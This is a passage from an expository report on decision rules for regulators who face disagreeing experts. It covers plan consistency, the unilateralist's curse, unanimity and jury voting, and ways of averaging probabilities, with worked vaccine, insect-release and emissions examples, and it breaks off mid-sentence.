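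Consider the plan to start with γ, switch to α if the strain is A, and continue with γ if it is B. Virologist 1 gives strain A a probability of 90%. Against it, she gives one month's work on γ a 10% chance and one month's work on α a 60% chance. Against strain B, she gives two months' work on γ a 65% chance. The expected number of effective vaccines is

$$0.9 \times (0.1+0.6) + 0.1 \times 0.65 = 0.695.$$

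Of the 27 possible plans, 20 are dominated. These are the other seven.

| First month | Then, if strain A | Then, if strain B | Virologist 1 | Virologist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | α | γ | 0.815 | 0.260 |
| α | α | β | 0.805 | 0.530 |
| β | α | β | 0.800 | 0.635 |
| β | α | γ | 0.790 | 0.680 |
| γ | α | β | 0.700 | 0.690 |
| γ | α | γ | 0.695 | 0.780 |
| γ | γ | γ | 0.335 | 0.800 |

The list shows how much each virologist would lose or gain from a compromise, though it doesn't determine which plan the manager should choose. If the manager moves from the first plan in the table to the fourth, virologist 1 loses only 0.025 and virologist 2 gains 0.42. Ekholm and Baker think even a manager who mostly trusts virologist 1 might accept that exchange.

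A manager who uses the worst-case rule plans to start with γ, then switch to α if the strain is A or continue with γ if it is B, because this plan has the highest minimum expected value, 0.695. If the strain turns out to be B, continuing with γ gives an expected 0.65 effective vaccines by virologist 1's figures and 0.80 by virologist 2's, while switching to β gives 0.70 by both. Under the worst-case rule, the manager now abandons the plan and switches to β.

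Before the month ended, virologist 1 thought strain B was unlikely, so she counted the extra 0.05 from β as only 0.005. Once the strain is known to be B, she counts the full 0.05.

*Minimax regret*, another rule, which minimises the largest shortfall from what each expert considers best, has the opposite problem. The manager who follows it starts with γ and plans to switch to β if the strain is B, but when strain B appears, the best choice under the rule is to stay with γ.

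### Broken plans and tempting alternatives

Ekholm and Baker call this failure *fallacious inconsistency*. An action in a plan that was best beforehand is no longer acceptable when the time comes, so the decision maker has to depart from the plan. In *fallible inconsistency*, an action that belonged to no acceptable plan beforehand becomes acceptable later. The decision maker can still carry out her plan, but she may be tempted to do something else. The two kinds of consistency that rule out these failures can differ only when a rule leaves some pairs of options unranked.

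Someone who discards only dominated plans never suffers fallacious inconsistency. Suppose that, after some result, every expert values a new action at least as highly as the planned one and one expert values it more.

1. Multiply each expert's two valuations by the probability that she originally gave to that result. The order stays the same.
2. Add what she expects from the plan after all the other results, which is the same in both cases.
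3. Every expert then values the revised plan at least as highly as the original beforehand, and one values it more. The original plan was therefore dominated from the start.

So if a plan was undominated, each action in it is still undominated when the time comes to take it. This holds even for the plan the worst-case manager abandoned. After strain B appears, virologist 2 still values γ above β, so the virologists have no unanimous reason to drop γ.

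Fallible inconsistency can still occur. Suppose the laboratory starts with β, planning to switch to α if the strain is A, and strain A appears. Virologist 1 prefers to switch, by 0.80 to 0.40, but virologist 2 prefers to continue with β, by 0.55 to 0.50, so continuing is now undominated. Before the laboratory started, however, every plan to start with β and continue with it after strain A was dominated, for example by the worst-case plan, which starts with γ. The laboratory can no longer start with γ, so the plans that dominated those plans are no longer available.

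The effect can be large. Ekholm and Baker also model a case in which the world sets an emissions target for 2030, learns something about climate sensitivity and damages, and then sets a target for 2070. Their panel combines two views of sensitivity with two of damages. If the world emits 32 gigatonnes in 2030 and then learns that damages are medium to high and sensitivity is low to medium, the plans that were undominated at the start call for about 9 to 11 gigatonnes in 2070. But when the 2070 decision arrives, anything from 8 to 15 gigatonnes is undominated. A government could therefore cut early on the advice of alarmed experts, relax later on the advice of unconcerned ones, and end up with a combination that the whole panel had rejected at the start.

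The insect regulator faces a similar danger. Withholding is undominated after a small catch, because B favours it, and after a large catch, because A does. If she withholds in both cases, she never takes a dominated action, but she carries out the plan "withhold whatever the count", which both advisers rank below "release whatever the count". This doesn't meet the formal definition of fallible inconsistency, because withholding after a small catch also belongs to the undominated plan "release only after many", but the harm is the same.

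She can avoid it by keeping to her plan, as Bewley's planned-behavior version of inertia requires. Ekholm and Baker point out that someone facing fallacious inconsistency would pay to bind herself in advance, whereas someone facing only the fallible kind doesn't need to, because nothing forces her to abandon her plan. They are less confident when one official makes the first decision and another makes the next, because the successor may see no reason to follow a plan he didn't make. In such cases, they suggest that maximising expected utility with a single probability distribution may be better.

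### When any one party can release

This report has so far assumed that one regulator alone decides. But often several parties can each release a technology without the others' consent. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in 1859. Thomas Austin, a grazier, did so expecting little harm, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue that such mistakes are likely even when everyone is well-meaning and unbiased. If each party acts on its own estimate of the benefits, the most optimistic party decides for everyone. The more parties there are, the more likely it is that at least one has badly overestimated the benefits. They call this the *unilateralist's curse*, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the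 one who most overestimated the prize's value.

In their model, a release has a true value $V$ that nobody knows. Each of $N$ judges sees $V$ plus an independent random error and favours release if her estimate is positive. Suppose there are five judges whose errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the true value is −1. A judge favours release only if her error exceeds 1, which has a probability $p$ of about 0.159. The probability that at least one judge favours it is

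$$1-(1-p)^5 = 1-0.841^5 \approx 0.58.$$

If any judge can release alone, a harmful release happens 58% of the time, although each judge would make the mistake only 16% of the time. Requiring more judges to agree reduces this risk but also blocks more good releases.

| Who must favour release | Chance of release if its true value is −1 | Chance of release if its true value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one judge | 58% | 99.99% |
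| One judge named in advance | 16% | 84% |
| At least three of five | 3% | 97% |
| At least four of five | 0.3% | 82% |
| All five | 0.01% | 42% |

Unanimity almost eliminates harmful releases, but it also blocks more than half of the beneficial ones. If proposals worth −1 and +1 are equally common, unanimity does exactly as badly on average as letting anyone act alone, and a majority does better than either. If the judges keep voting by their own estimates, unanimity beats a majority only when harmful proposals outnumber beneficial ones by about 18 to 1. Even at that ratio, requiring four votes would be better, and unanimity becomes the best of these rules only at about 149 to 1.

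The curse is therefore a strong argument against letting one party release a technology alone, but a weak argument for giving each party a veto. Bostrom and colleagues treat a lone veto as the same curse in reverse, because the most pessimistic party decides for everyone. One of their examples is the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. They think a majority vote would work well in many cases, because it follows the middle estimate and limits the influence of outliers at either end.

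It is harder to say who should be included when counting a majority. A vote among the parties able to release something leaves out the people the release would affect, and it may also leave out parties that never developed the ability because they thought it was a bad idea. National regulators don't solve the problem if an organism can cross borders, because it will spread from whichever country judged it most favourably, even if every country follows its own law.

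### Judges who allow for one another

These percentages assume that each judge follows her own estimate. A more sophisticated judge who can release the technology alone would notice that her decision matters only if all the others have declined. Their refusals are evidence that she is too optimistic, so she should act only if her estimate is well above zero. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if true values also follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two judges and 1 for four.

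With four judges and a threshold of 1, the chance of releasing a technology whose true value is −1 falls from about 50% to 9%, while the chance of releasing one whose true value is +1 is still 94%. The judges need no veto or communication to achieve this, but each has to know roughly how many others could act, how reliable they are, and that they are reasoning in the same way. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can usually manage this.

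The same reasoning weakens a veto. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) study juries that must agree unanimously to convict. A juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others have voted guilty. In that case they presumably had reasons, so she may vote guilty even though her own impression favours innocence. When every juror reasons like this, unanimity offers much less protection than it seems to. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show that it may make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals likely, and that a larger jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

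Suppose that release, like conviction, needs the votes of all five judges. They know that the true value is either −1 or +1, with equal probability, and each takes into account that her vote matters only if the other four favour release. In equilibrium, when no judge can do better by changing her own strategy, each votes for release unless her estimate is below about −1.1. Harmful releases then happen about 5% of the time, compared with 0.01% if the judges followed their own estimates, and beneficial ones about 92% of the time, compared with 42%. The judges' strategy removes most of the extra caution that unanimity would otherwise provide, and the result is slightly worse on both counts than a majority vote by judges who follow their own estimates.

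*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three or six people in a jury-like situation, varying the voting rule and whether they could deliberate. Under unanimity, many voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence, as the theory predicts. The groups' final decisions matched the theory less well than the individual votes did.

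Unanimity also has defenders. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) extends the model, addresses communication and mistrials, and identifies conditions under which jurors have no reason to vote against their own information. When jurors vote sincerely under these conditions, the unanimity rule produces fewer errors than any other voting rule. The possibility of a mistrial makes a large difference because a divided jury then reaches no verdict, whereas under inertia a divided panel automatically keeps the status quo. An agency could imitate a mistrial by commissioning more evidence whenever its panel splits. A single objection would then do less harm, provided the agency could wait.

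### When the judges make the same mistake

Unanimous agreement is most convincing when the judges' errors are independent. If all five rely on the same flawed study and make exactly the same error, they always vote the same way. The voting rule then makes no difference, and a release worth −1 goes ahead 16% of the time.

In a less extreme case, half of the variance of each judge's error comes from a source that all five share. If any one judge may act, the chance of a harmful release falls from 58% to about 41%, because the group has fewer independent chances to make a mistake. If all five must agree, the chance rises roughly 150-fold, from 0.01% to about 1.5%. Shared errors make the curse milder and the veto less protective, so a veto helps less than it would if errors were independent. Judges may also agree for conflicting reasons, as A and B did before the trap count.

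The worst case is when somebody has influenced the judges. *When Consensus Acquits* argues that unanimity can then be a reason for suspicion, because an honest panel and a captured one are hardest to tell apart when they are unanimous. Its example is the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which would acquit a defendant if every judge voted to convict. Similarly, if a company had chosen all five advisers on its own product, a vote of four to one for release might be more reassuring than a vote of five to none. Yet a regulator who required unanimity would approve the product only after the five-to-none vote.

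### The record of acting alone

Another objection is that people who acted without permission have often done a great deal of good. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who devised the urn example and leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of Ellsberg's colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought that publishing them would do no good. If he had deferred to the majority, the papers would have stayed secret, and a veto would have let any one of them stop him.

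Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures. They also suggest that a wider vote, including members of the public, might have supported Ellsberg. But then the outcome again depends on who chooses the voters.

An earlier working paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), suggests that even if unilateral action has done more good than harm so far, this may have been luck. So many gambles would be unlikely to pay off by chance if they were independent, but they may not have been. If they all depended on whether science and innovation would turn out well for humanity, they amounted to one large bet that happened to succeed, and the record gives no reason to continue acting unilaterally.

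Another explanation is that people used to defer too much to authority, and the curse partly corrected for this. If they still defer too much, removing the curse could make matters worse. Bostrom and colleagues think this excessive deference has probably weakened in science since the Enlightenment, so acting alone is now more dangerous. They are less worried about a field that is already too cautious, but that possibility matters to a regulator considering a veto. If no one can release the insect without her approval, she has already removed the curse, and giving each of her advisers a veto mainly adds the risk that one mistaken adviser will block a release that should go ahead.

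## The case for averaging the experts or softening the worst case

A regulator who thinks that a veto or the worst-case rule gives pessimists too much power can instead assign each adviser a weight, use the weights to combine their probabilities into one distribution, and pick the option with the highest expected utility.

If she gives A and B equal weight, the average probability is 45% for a harmless insect with a small catch and 45% for a harmless insect with a large catch. The two harmful combinations get 5% each. The probability of harm is therefore 10% both before the count and after either result. Release is worth 0.4 throughout, so she still approves it.

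Other weights work too. Let $w$ be the weight of the adviser who objects after the count, which is B after a small catch and A after a large one. The average probability of harm is then $0.2w$, and release is worth $1-1.2w$, which is positive when $w$ is below 5/6. The two advisers' weights add up to one, so they can't both exceed 5/6, and the regulator will therefore release after a small catch, a large catch, or both. If she gives B a weight of 90%, she withholds after a small catch and releases after a large one, as she would have planned from the start.

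### Averaging before or after the count

The regulator can still go wrong if she averages the experts' views afresh each time she decides. Suppose A now thinks that a large catch has a 20% probability and would mean a 50% chance of harm, while a small catch would rule harm out. B thinks the same, but with large and small swapped. Both still put the overall chance of harm at 10% and value release at 0.4, so the regulator approves it.

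The traps then catch almost nothing. A now puts the chance of harm at 0% and B puts it at 50%. If the regulator takes the plain average, she gets 25%, values release at −0.5 and withholds. She would also have withheld after a large catch, so she was certain to reverse her earlier decision even though she never used the worst case.

If she had averaged the advisers' original distributions and then applied Bayes' rule to the average, she would have stayed at 10%. The difference comes from the advisers' forecasts of the count. A gave a small catch a probability of 80% and B gave it 20%, and Bayes' rule moves weight towards whoever expected the result $E$:

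$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,P_i(E)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(E)}.$$

A's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and B's falls to 0.2, so the average probability of harm is $0.2 \times 50\% = 10\%$. In the original example, both advisers gave each count a probability of one half, so seeing the count would not change their weights.

Yang gives a starker example. Alice puts a 90% probability on no disease outbreak and 10% on a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When they learn that there is an outbreak, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Someone who meets them now and finds them equally credible will split the probability evenly between mild and severe. But anyone who heard their earlier forecasts will trust Alice less, and the formula cuts her weight from 1/2 to 1/11. Yang concludes that averaging before and after the news needn't give the same answer, because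 a person who waits loses evidence about who is credible. He requires the answers to match only in certain cases where the news is no evidence of who forecast better.

Geometric averaging makes them match in every case. The average probability of a state $s$ is proportional to $\prod_i P_i(s)^{w_i}$, so for any two states $s$ and $t$ that all the experts consider possible,

$$\frac{P(s)}{P(t)} = \prod_i \left(\frac{P_i(s)}{P_i(t)}\right)^{w_i}.$$

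A result eliminates some states but doesn't change the ratios between the probabilities each expert gives to the remaining states. The ratios in the average therefore stay the same, whether the regulator averages the opinions before or after the result. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, proves that, with three or more states, averaging this way is the only continuous method that always gives the same answer in either order and adopts any distribution that all the experts share. The proof assumes that there is at least one state every expert considers possible.

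However, geometric averaging lets one expert eliminate a possibility by giving it a probability of zero. In the original insect example, A rules out harm with a small catch and B rules out harm with a large one. Their geometric average therefore puts harm at 0%, although both put it at 10%. If each adviser instead put harm at 1% after the catch they find reassuring and 19% after the one they find alarming, the geometric average would be about 4.6%.

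The distortion can also go the other way. Suppose A and B each give a probability of 5% to harm with a small catch and 5% to harm with a large one. But A is certain that a harmless insect would produce a small catch, and B is certain that it would produce a large one. Each harmless state then has a probability of zero from one of the advisers, so the geometric average rules out both and the probability of harm becomes 100%. The regulator would refuse a release that both advisers value at 0.4.

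These results depend on how finely she divides the states. If she had listed only "harmless" and "harmful", the geometric average would have been 10% each time. Dietrich grants that plain averaging is more robust to such choices, provided that the experts' opinions don't change when somebody draws finer distinctions. He doubts this condition holds, since people often revise their beliefs when they notice new possibilities. But A and B had the trap count in mind all along, so plain averaging seems safer for the regulator. If she averages once and then updates the result by Bayes' rule, she is as dynamically consistent as a single expert.

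Yang proves that only a method that copies one expert can make the two answers match in every case and also meet his two requirements about unanimity. Geometric averaging does not meet both requirements, because it can overrule a consensus, as the example with 100% harm shows.

### Agreement for conflicting reasons

A regulator who averages gives the advisers' initial consensus no special status. Mongin (2015) gives a reason for this in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, where he calls a unanimous preference spurious if people share it for conflicting reasons. He imagines a poor, traditional country considering a bridge to a fast-modernising neighbour. Some citizens want the bridge because they expect it to end the old way of life, while the others expect it to add a little convenience without threatening that way of life.

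In an invented example, the modernisers put the chance of upheaval at 80% and value upheaval at +1 and continuity at −1. The traditionalists put the chance of upheaval at 20% and have the opposite values. Each group therefore values the bridge at 0.6, compared with 0 for no bridge. But if both groups gave upheaval the same probability $q$, the bridge would be worth $2q-1$ to the modernisers and $1-2q$ to the traditionalists, so at least one group would have no reason to want it. Mongin argues that an organisation offering to pay for the bridge should give the citizens' agreement no weight. He doesn't conclude that it should refuse to build, because the groups' conflicting reasons don't support refusing either.

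Averaging can overrule this kind of agreement. In a story that Dietrich adapts from a 2004 paper by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, two gentlemen each favour a duel because each expects to win. Their expected utilities from fighting are 0.10 and 0.85, but if a mediator averages their utilities and their probabilities separately, the duel has an expected utility of −0.75 for the pair. A plain average of the probabilities can't overrule A and B in this way, because they share one utility scale.

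Theorists have tried to identify which agreements deserve respect. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler respect a shared preference between two options if the options' outcomes depend only on events to which everybody gives the same probability. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No‐Betting‐Pareto Dominance*, require that a single belief could justify the preference for everyone. The agreement about the bridge fails both tests. A and B's agreement passes both, because both advisers put the probability of harm at 10% and each would still favor release under the other's distribution. Gilboa and Samuelson, in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, argue that the single-belief test may be too narrow for people who don't have one definite probability distribution.

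But A and B's reasons for their shared 10% do conflict. Dietrich calls a consensus indirectly spurious if it rests on a shared belief that people hold for conflicting reasons. For example, two people may both expect Brexit to harm the British economy, one because he thinks government advisers predicted harm and were right, the other because he thinks they denied it and were wrong. Similarly, A fears the insect will persist, while B fears it will escape. Dietrich would require the regulator to follow a consensus only if the experts shared the whole probability distribution, which A and B don't.

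If so, the consensus before the count deserved less weight than the consensus-or-worst-case rule gave it, and its collapse afterwards is less surprising. The regulator who averaged had given two conflicting accounts equal weight from the start. The count gave her no reason to prefer either, so she has no reason to change her verdict.

An agreed probability can be misleading even when nobody has made a mistake. Mongin describes an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Two people each draw a ball and put it back without telling anyone its colour. An observer then asks each person whether the total number of white balls drawn is more likely even or odd. Someone who drew a white ball will say "odd", because the other person probably drew a black one. If both say "odd", the observer should infer that both drew white balls and that the total is even.

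The same thing could happen with an insect that is harmful if and only if it has two genetic defects, each with an independent 10% probability. Each of two advisers tests for a different defect and finds it. Each now reports a 10% chance of harm and values release at 0.4. The plain and geometric averages are both 10%, but the insect is certainly harmful. The advisers would discover this if they compared their figures, so the regulator should have them do that before she relies on their agreement. In Mongin's example one exchange is enough, though he suspects that more complicated cases would need several.

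### Between the worst case and the average

A regulator may want to be more cautious than the average without acting on the lowest figure alone. One option is a *worst-best mixture*, which economists call α-maxmin. She values each option at $\alpha$ times its lowest expected utility plus $1-\alpha$ times its highest. In the original example, release after a small catch is worth

$$\alpha \times (-0.2) + (1-\alpha) \times 1 = 1 - 1.2\alpha,$$

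so she releases if $\alpha$ is below 5/6. This is the same figure as for the objector's weight in a plain average, but here the weight follows the objection. A regulator with $\alpha = 0.9$ puts 90% on B after a small catch and 90% on A after a large one, so she withholds both times and the sure reversal returns.

The mixture also does not depend on how many advisers hold each view. If 99 advisers put harm at 10% and one puts it at 20%, the regulator releases when $\alpha$ is below 2/3. She does the same if 99 put it at 20% and one at 10%. With a plain average, she would release in the first case, where the average is 10.1%, and withhold in the second, where it is 19.9%.

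With a low $\alpha$, the regulator can even have a sure reversal towards release. Suppose both advisers put the probability of harm at 20%. Both think the count has two equally likely results, one that would raise this probability to 40% and one that would lower it to 0%, but they disagree about which result would do which. Before the count, both value release at −0.2, so the regulator withholds. After either result, one adviser values release at −1.4 and the other at 1. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the regulator values it at 0.04 and releases. A regulator who follows the worst-case rule can never have a sure reversal towards release when withholding has a fixed value.

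*Minimax regret*, which reversed a plan in the vaccine example, measures how much each option would lose compared with the option each expert considers best. After a small catch, A thinks withholding would lose 1, and B thinks releasing would lose 0.2. Releasing has the smaller maximum regret, so the regulator releases.

With two options, this is often a simple test. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, describe a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating a possible illness aggressively. Treatment works equally well whether or not the patient is ill. The doctor knows only that the probability of illness lies in a range that includes the threshold for treatment. To minimise the largest regret, the doctor compares the midpoint of the range with that threshold. The insect regulator's range is 0% to 20%, and its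 midpoint of 10% is below her threshold of 1 in 6.

*Smooth ambiguity aversion* takes every expert's valuation into account but gives low ones extra importance. The regulator passes each valuation through an increasing, concave function $\phi$ and then takes the weighted average:

$$V(f) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi\big(E_{P_i}[u(f)]\big).$$

Because $\phi$ curves downwards, a low valuation lowers the average of $\phi$ more than an equally high one raises it. With $\phi(x) = -e^{-\theta x}$, a larger $\theta$ means more curvature and more caution. After a small catch, the regulator with equal weights releases if $\tfrac12(e^{-\theta}+e^{0.2\theta})$ is below 1, which holds for $\theta$ up to about 3.4. She values the release the same as a sure gain of 0.23 at $\theta = 1$, and the same as a sure loss of 0.06 at $\theta = 5$. Her rule approaches averaging as $\theta$ nears zero and the worst-case rule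 as $\theta$ becomes very large.

All these regulators approve release before the count, because both advisers value it at 0.4 at that point. The table shows when they still approve it after the count. The last column uses the changed example, in which each adviser gives the alarming count a probability of 20% and would put the probability of harm at 50% after seeing it. The advisers start with equal weights, and the regulator with smooth ambiguity aversion updates these weights by Bayes' rule.

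| Rule | Release after either count, original example | Release after either count, changed example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | No | No |
| Plain average, weights shifted by Bayes' rule | Yes | Yes |
| Plain average, equal weights every time | Yes | No |
| Worst-best mixture | If $\alpha$ is below 5/6 | If $\alpha$ is below 1/3 |
| Minimax regret | Yes | No |
| Smooth ambiguity aversion | If $\theta$ is below about 3.4 | If $\theta$ is below about 0.45 |

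Softening the worst case therefore makes a sure reversal less likely but doesn't rule it out. Of the rules in the table, only the plain average with shifting weights guarantees that the regulator keeps to her plan in every problem. Ekholm and Baker note that theorists have made other rules consistent by valuing later decisions first and working backwards, as Klibanoff and co-authors did in a version of smooth ambiguity aversion. With $\theta = 5$ in the original example, a regulator who did this would foresee the value of −0.06 after either count and refuse the release at once, much as she did with the enlarged panel.

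To apply minimax regret, Dominitz and Manski follow Wald and choose a complete plan before any data arrive. In the changed example, the plan "release whatever the count" has a largest regret of 0.4, the lowest of the four plans. But the regulator would have to stick to it even after a small catch, when B puts harm at 50% and applying the same rule afresh would lead her to withhold. Dominitz and Manski acknowledge that planning this way is controversial when nothing forces the decision maker to commit.

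### Where the weights come from

Nobody can prove that A deserves a weight of 60% and B 40%, and a company or campaign group could fairly ask a regulator to defend her figures. She doesn't always need exact ones. In the original example, any weight below 5/6 for the objector leads to release, so she only has to argue that B is less than five times as credible as A. If the advisers' estimates are 10% and 20%, the decision changes when the more worried adviser's weight reaches 2/3. If they are 10% and 50%, it changes at 1/6, and the decision then depends mostly on the choice of weights. Publishing this switching point would let critics see how much depends on the regulator's judgement.

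The worst-case rule doesn't really avoid the problem of weighting the advisers. It effectively gives all the weight to whichever adviser predicts the worse outcome, which would be even harder to justify than averaging them.

Bayes' rule can update the weights as results arrive, but it can't supply the starting weights. It also treats each adviser's whole account as either right or wrong, so when an adviser predicts trap counts well, her opinion about harm gains weight too, even if she knows little about what the insect would do to an ecosystem. An adviser who gave the observed result a probability of zero permanently loses all influence. A regulator who believes that each adviser is right about some things would do better to build a new joint distribution with them than to keep adjusting two weights.

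Martin Peterson, whose theorem against a cruder precautionary rule was discussed earlier, proposed in 2007 that a precautionary appraisal should consider all expert views, including those of less influential experts. He warned that a combined probability can look more precise than the evidence allows. Two experts who both say 10% have the same simple average as two who say 0% and 20%, though a regulator might reasonably want more research in the second case. But she can publish all the opinions alongside the average and use the average only for making the decision. Peterson's own proposal would permit her to believe a claim if at least some of the experts believed it, which would let her disregard the others.

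### Rare disasters and missing possibilities

Critics of averaging also worry that it hides warnings of catastrophe. Suppose a release is worth +1 without a disaster and −1,000 with one. Nine advisers put the probability of disaster at one in a million, and the tenth puts it at 2%. The plain average is about 0.2%, which gives release an expected value of about −1, so the regulator withholds the technology. The geometric average is less than three in a million, so she would release it if she used that instead.

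The worry therefore applies to geometric averaging and majority voting, but much less to a plain average, as long as the regulator enters the full size of the loss. The tenth adviser nearly has a veto here, because any figure above about 1% from her would stop the release. That is reasonable if she has noticed a real danger, but if she is exaggerating, averaging gives little protection when the possible loss is so large.

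Combining opinions can't reveal a danger that none of the advisers has thought of. Dominitz and Manski try to allow for such dangers. They give each possible state a *degree of membership* between 0 and 1 to show how fully the decision maker counts it as possible. Unlike probabilities, these numbers don't have to add up to one. In one example, a planner gives a degree of membership to each existing climate model without assuming that any is correct. A regulator could treat A's and B's accounts of the insect in the same way.

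Weighting the worst case like this doesn't soften it. After a small catch, B values release at −0.2, and a small degree of membership brings that figure closer to zero but still leaves it below the 0 for withholding. The rule therefore favours withholding unless B's degree of membership is exactly zero. When all the values are positive, the results can be perverse. Suppose one adviser values two policies at 10 and 9 and another values them at 4 and 6, with degrees of membership of 0.3 and 1. The lowest weighted values are 3 and 2.7, so the regulator chooses the first policy. If she came to trust the first adviser completely, the lowest values would be 4 and 6, and she would switch to the second policy, even though that adviser prefers the first. Dominitz and Manski's own example of this failure assumes negative values, with which it can't occur. They recommend weighted sums or weighted regret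 instead. In the insect example, both give the familiar answer, which is to release unless B has more than five times A's weight.

They then add a *residual state* for whatever nobody has listed. The decision maker can't say what each option would be worth in that state, but she may be able to set limits on the difference between them. Suppose A and B each have a degree of membership of 0.5, so that release after a small catch has a weighted advantage of 0.4. The regulator gives the residual state 0.05 and thinks release would be 2 to 20 worse than withholding there, which makes the weighted loss between 0.1 and 1. Since 0.4 lies inside that range, the weighted sums don't rank the two options. Weighted regret favours withholding, because the largest regret is 1 for release and 0.5 for withholding. If release could be at most 7 worse in the residual state, both methods would favour release.

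This makes explicit one argument for precaution, that a new organism may cause more unforeseen harm than a familiar pest. But the decision then depends on two figures that no adviser supplied, and Dominitz and Manski admit that a decision maker may find it hard to assign the residual state any degree of membership. They intend to ask real decision makers for such numbers and study how those people would use them.

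## Is a foreseeable reversal a defect?

The remedies so far are all meant to keep the regulator from approving the insect today and withdrawing approval after the count. Decision theorists disagree about whether she needs to be stopped from doing this, and about what she would lose if she were.

Both advisers value release at 0.4 if nobody counts the traps, but if staff count them, the reversal leaves the regulator with 0. A regulator who foresees this would give up as much as 0.4 to cancel a free count. She might also rush the release through before staff empty the traps.

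She wants to avoid the count only because she listens to both advisers. If she listened to just one, whichever it was, her best plan would be worth 0.5 with the count and 0.4 without it, so she would give up as much as 0.1 to have it.

In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein list consequences of ambiguity-aversion theories that most economists would consider absurd or irrational, including aversion to information. Their earlier draft, *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008), gives the details and borrows a test of rationality from Gilboa and Schmeidler. A choice passes if the person doesn't regret it after the analysis is explained to her without any new facts. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a statistician who paid not to see data would fail. Their criticism covers the worst-case rule and other complete rankings that produce Ellsberg's choices, but they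 leave aside Bewley's theory and minimax regret.

A regulator who doesn't foresee the reversal does even worse. Suppose she spends 0.1 to prepare the release, because both advisers still value it at 0.3 after that expense. When the count comes in, she withholds and has lost 0.1 in every state of the world. Withholding from the start would have left her with 0 in every state. In *Two out of three ain't bad*, his 2009 reply to Al-Najjar and Weinstein, Siniscalchi defends the theories they attack but agrees that this kind of short-sightedness isn't rational.

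Siniscalchi's title refers to three things a theorist might want: freedom to model any attitude to unclear odds, consequentialism and dynamic consistency. No theory can fully provide all three. Enlarging the panel restricts the freedom to model attitudes, and each of the other responses gives up either consequentialism or dynamic consistency.

### Keeping to the first ruling

The regulator could give up consequentialism and carry out her first ruling whatever the count turned out to be. Mark Machina defended this approach in 1989 for choices with known probabilities, and Hanany and Klibanoff later developed it for decision makers with several probability distributions. As with Bewley's planned behavior, she would secure the 0.4 but would have to override whichever adviser the count had alarmed. After a small catch, she would defend the ruling by saying that her plan was good overall. That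 defence relies on what would have happened after a large catch, which can no longer occur.

Hanany and Klibanoff make the later ruling match the plan by changing which opinions the decision maker updates. Siniscalchi describes one of their methods. If the panel includes every mixture of A and B, the method works as follows for the insect.

1. Find the opinions under which "release whatever the count" was the best of the four plans. These are the mixtures that give each adviser a weight between 1/6 and 5/6.
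2. After a small catch, find the lowest value that any of these mixtures gives to release. It is $1 - 1.2 \times 5/6 = 0$.
3. Keep every opinion on the panel that now values release at 0 or more, and drop the others.

B values release at −0.2, so the regulator drops him. After a large catch, she drops A by the same steps. The worst case for release is then 0, which is no worse than withholding, so she can keep to her plan.

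She always drops the adviser who has become alarmed, because he objects to what she intended to do. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think people should change their beliefs only in response to facts. In one of their examples, an urn holds 120 balls, 40 black and the rest red or yellow in an unknown proportion. A player can pay 3 for a bet that pays 10 if the ball drawn is yellow. She then learns if the ball is yellow, even if she didn't buy the bet. If it isn't, she bets on black or red for a prize of 10.

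Buying the yellow prize and then betting on red wins with 80 of the 120 balls, so the plan is worth about 6.7 minus the fee, or 3.7. If she doesn't buy, her best plan is to bet on black, which is worth 3.3, so she buys the prize and bets on red. If the fee had been 4, she would have declined the prize and bet on black. When the ball isn't yellow, her bet seems to depend on money she has already spent or saved, although she has the same information and the same choice of bets either way.

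Siniscalchi replies that someone who gives up consequentialism has agreed to let past choices matter. The fee is also something of a distraction. The yellow prize changes her bet, because winning on red *or* yellow gives her odds she knows. Still, Siniscalchi is troubled that, under this approach, a person who receives the same information in two situations may see different amounts of uncertainty in them.

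A regulator who wants to drop advisers could choose which to drop by their forecasts instead of their objections. *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating* (Kovach, 2015) proposes keeping only those opinions that gave the observed result a high enough probability compared with the best forecast. In the example where A gave a small catch a probability of 80% and B gave it 20%, the regulator might require at least 60% of the best forecast's 80%, or 48%. After a small catch, she would drop B and release, and after a large one, she would drop A and release. She could at least point to evidence for dropping an adviser. But like maximum-likelihood updating, this doesn't help in the original example, where both advisers forecast each count equally well.

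The regulator also needs a way to commit to her plan. She could issue a licence she cannot revoke, or a legislature could give the second decision to an office that checks only whether the company has met its conditions. But an arrangement that stopped her from reacting to B's alarm would also stop her from reacting if the traps revealed something that alarmed both advisers, so she would have to list such exceptions in advance.

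### Plans that are hard to defend afterwards

Keeping to the first ruling makes sense only if it was the better judgement. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* uses an example that Stoye published in 2009 to show that it may not be. A researcher tosses a fair coin for each of 1,100 patients to decide whether they get a new treatment or the usual one. Before seeing any results, she adopts the rule that minimises maximum regret across all the success rates the treatments might have. The rule adds half a point to a treatment's score for each success, subtracts half a point for each failure, and chooses the treatment with the higher score.

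Suppose the coin puts only 100 patients on the new treatment and 99 of them recover, while 550 of the 1,000 on the usual treatment recover. The scores are

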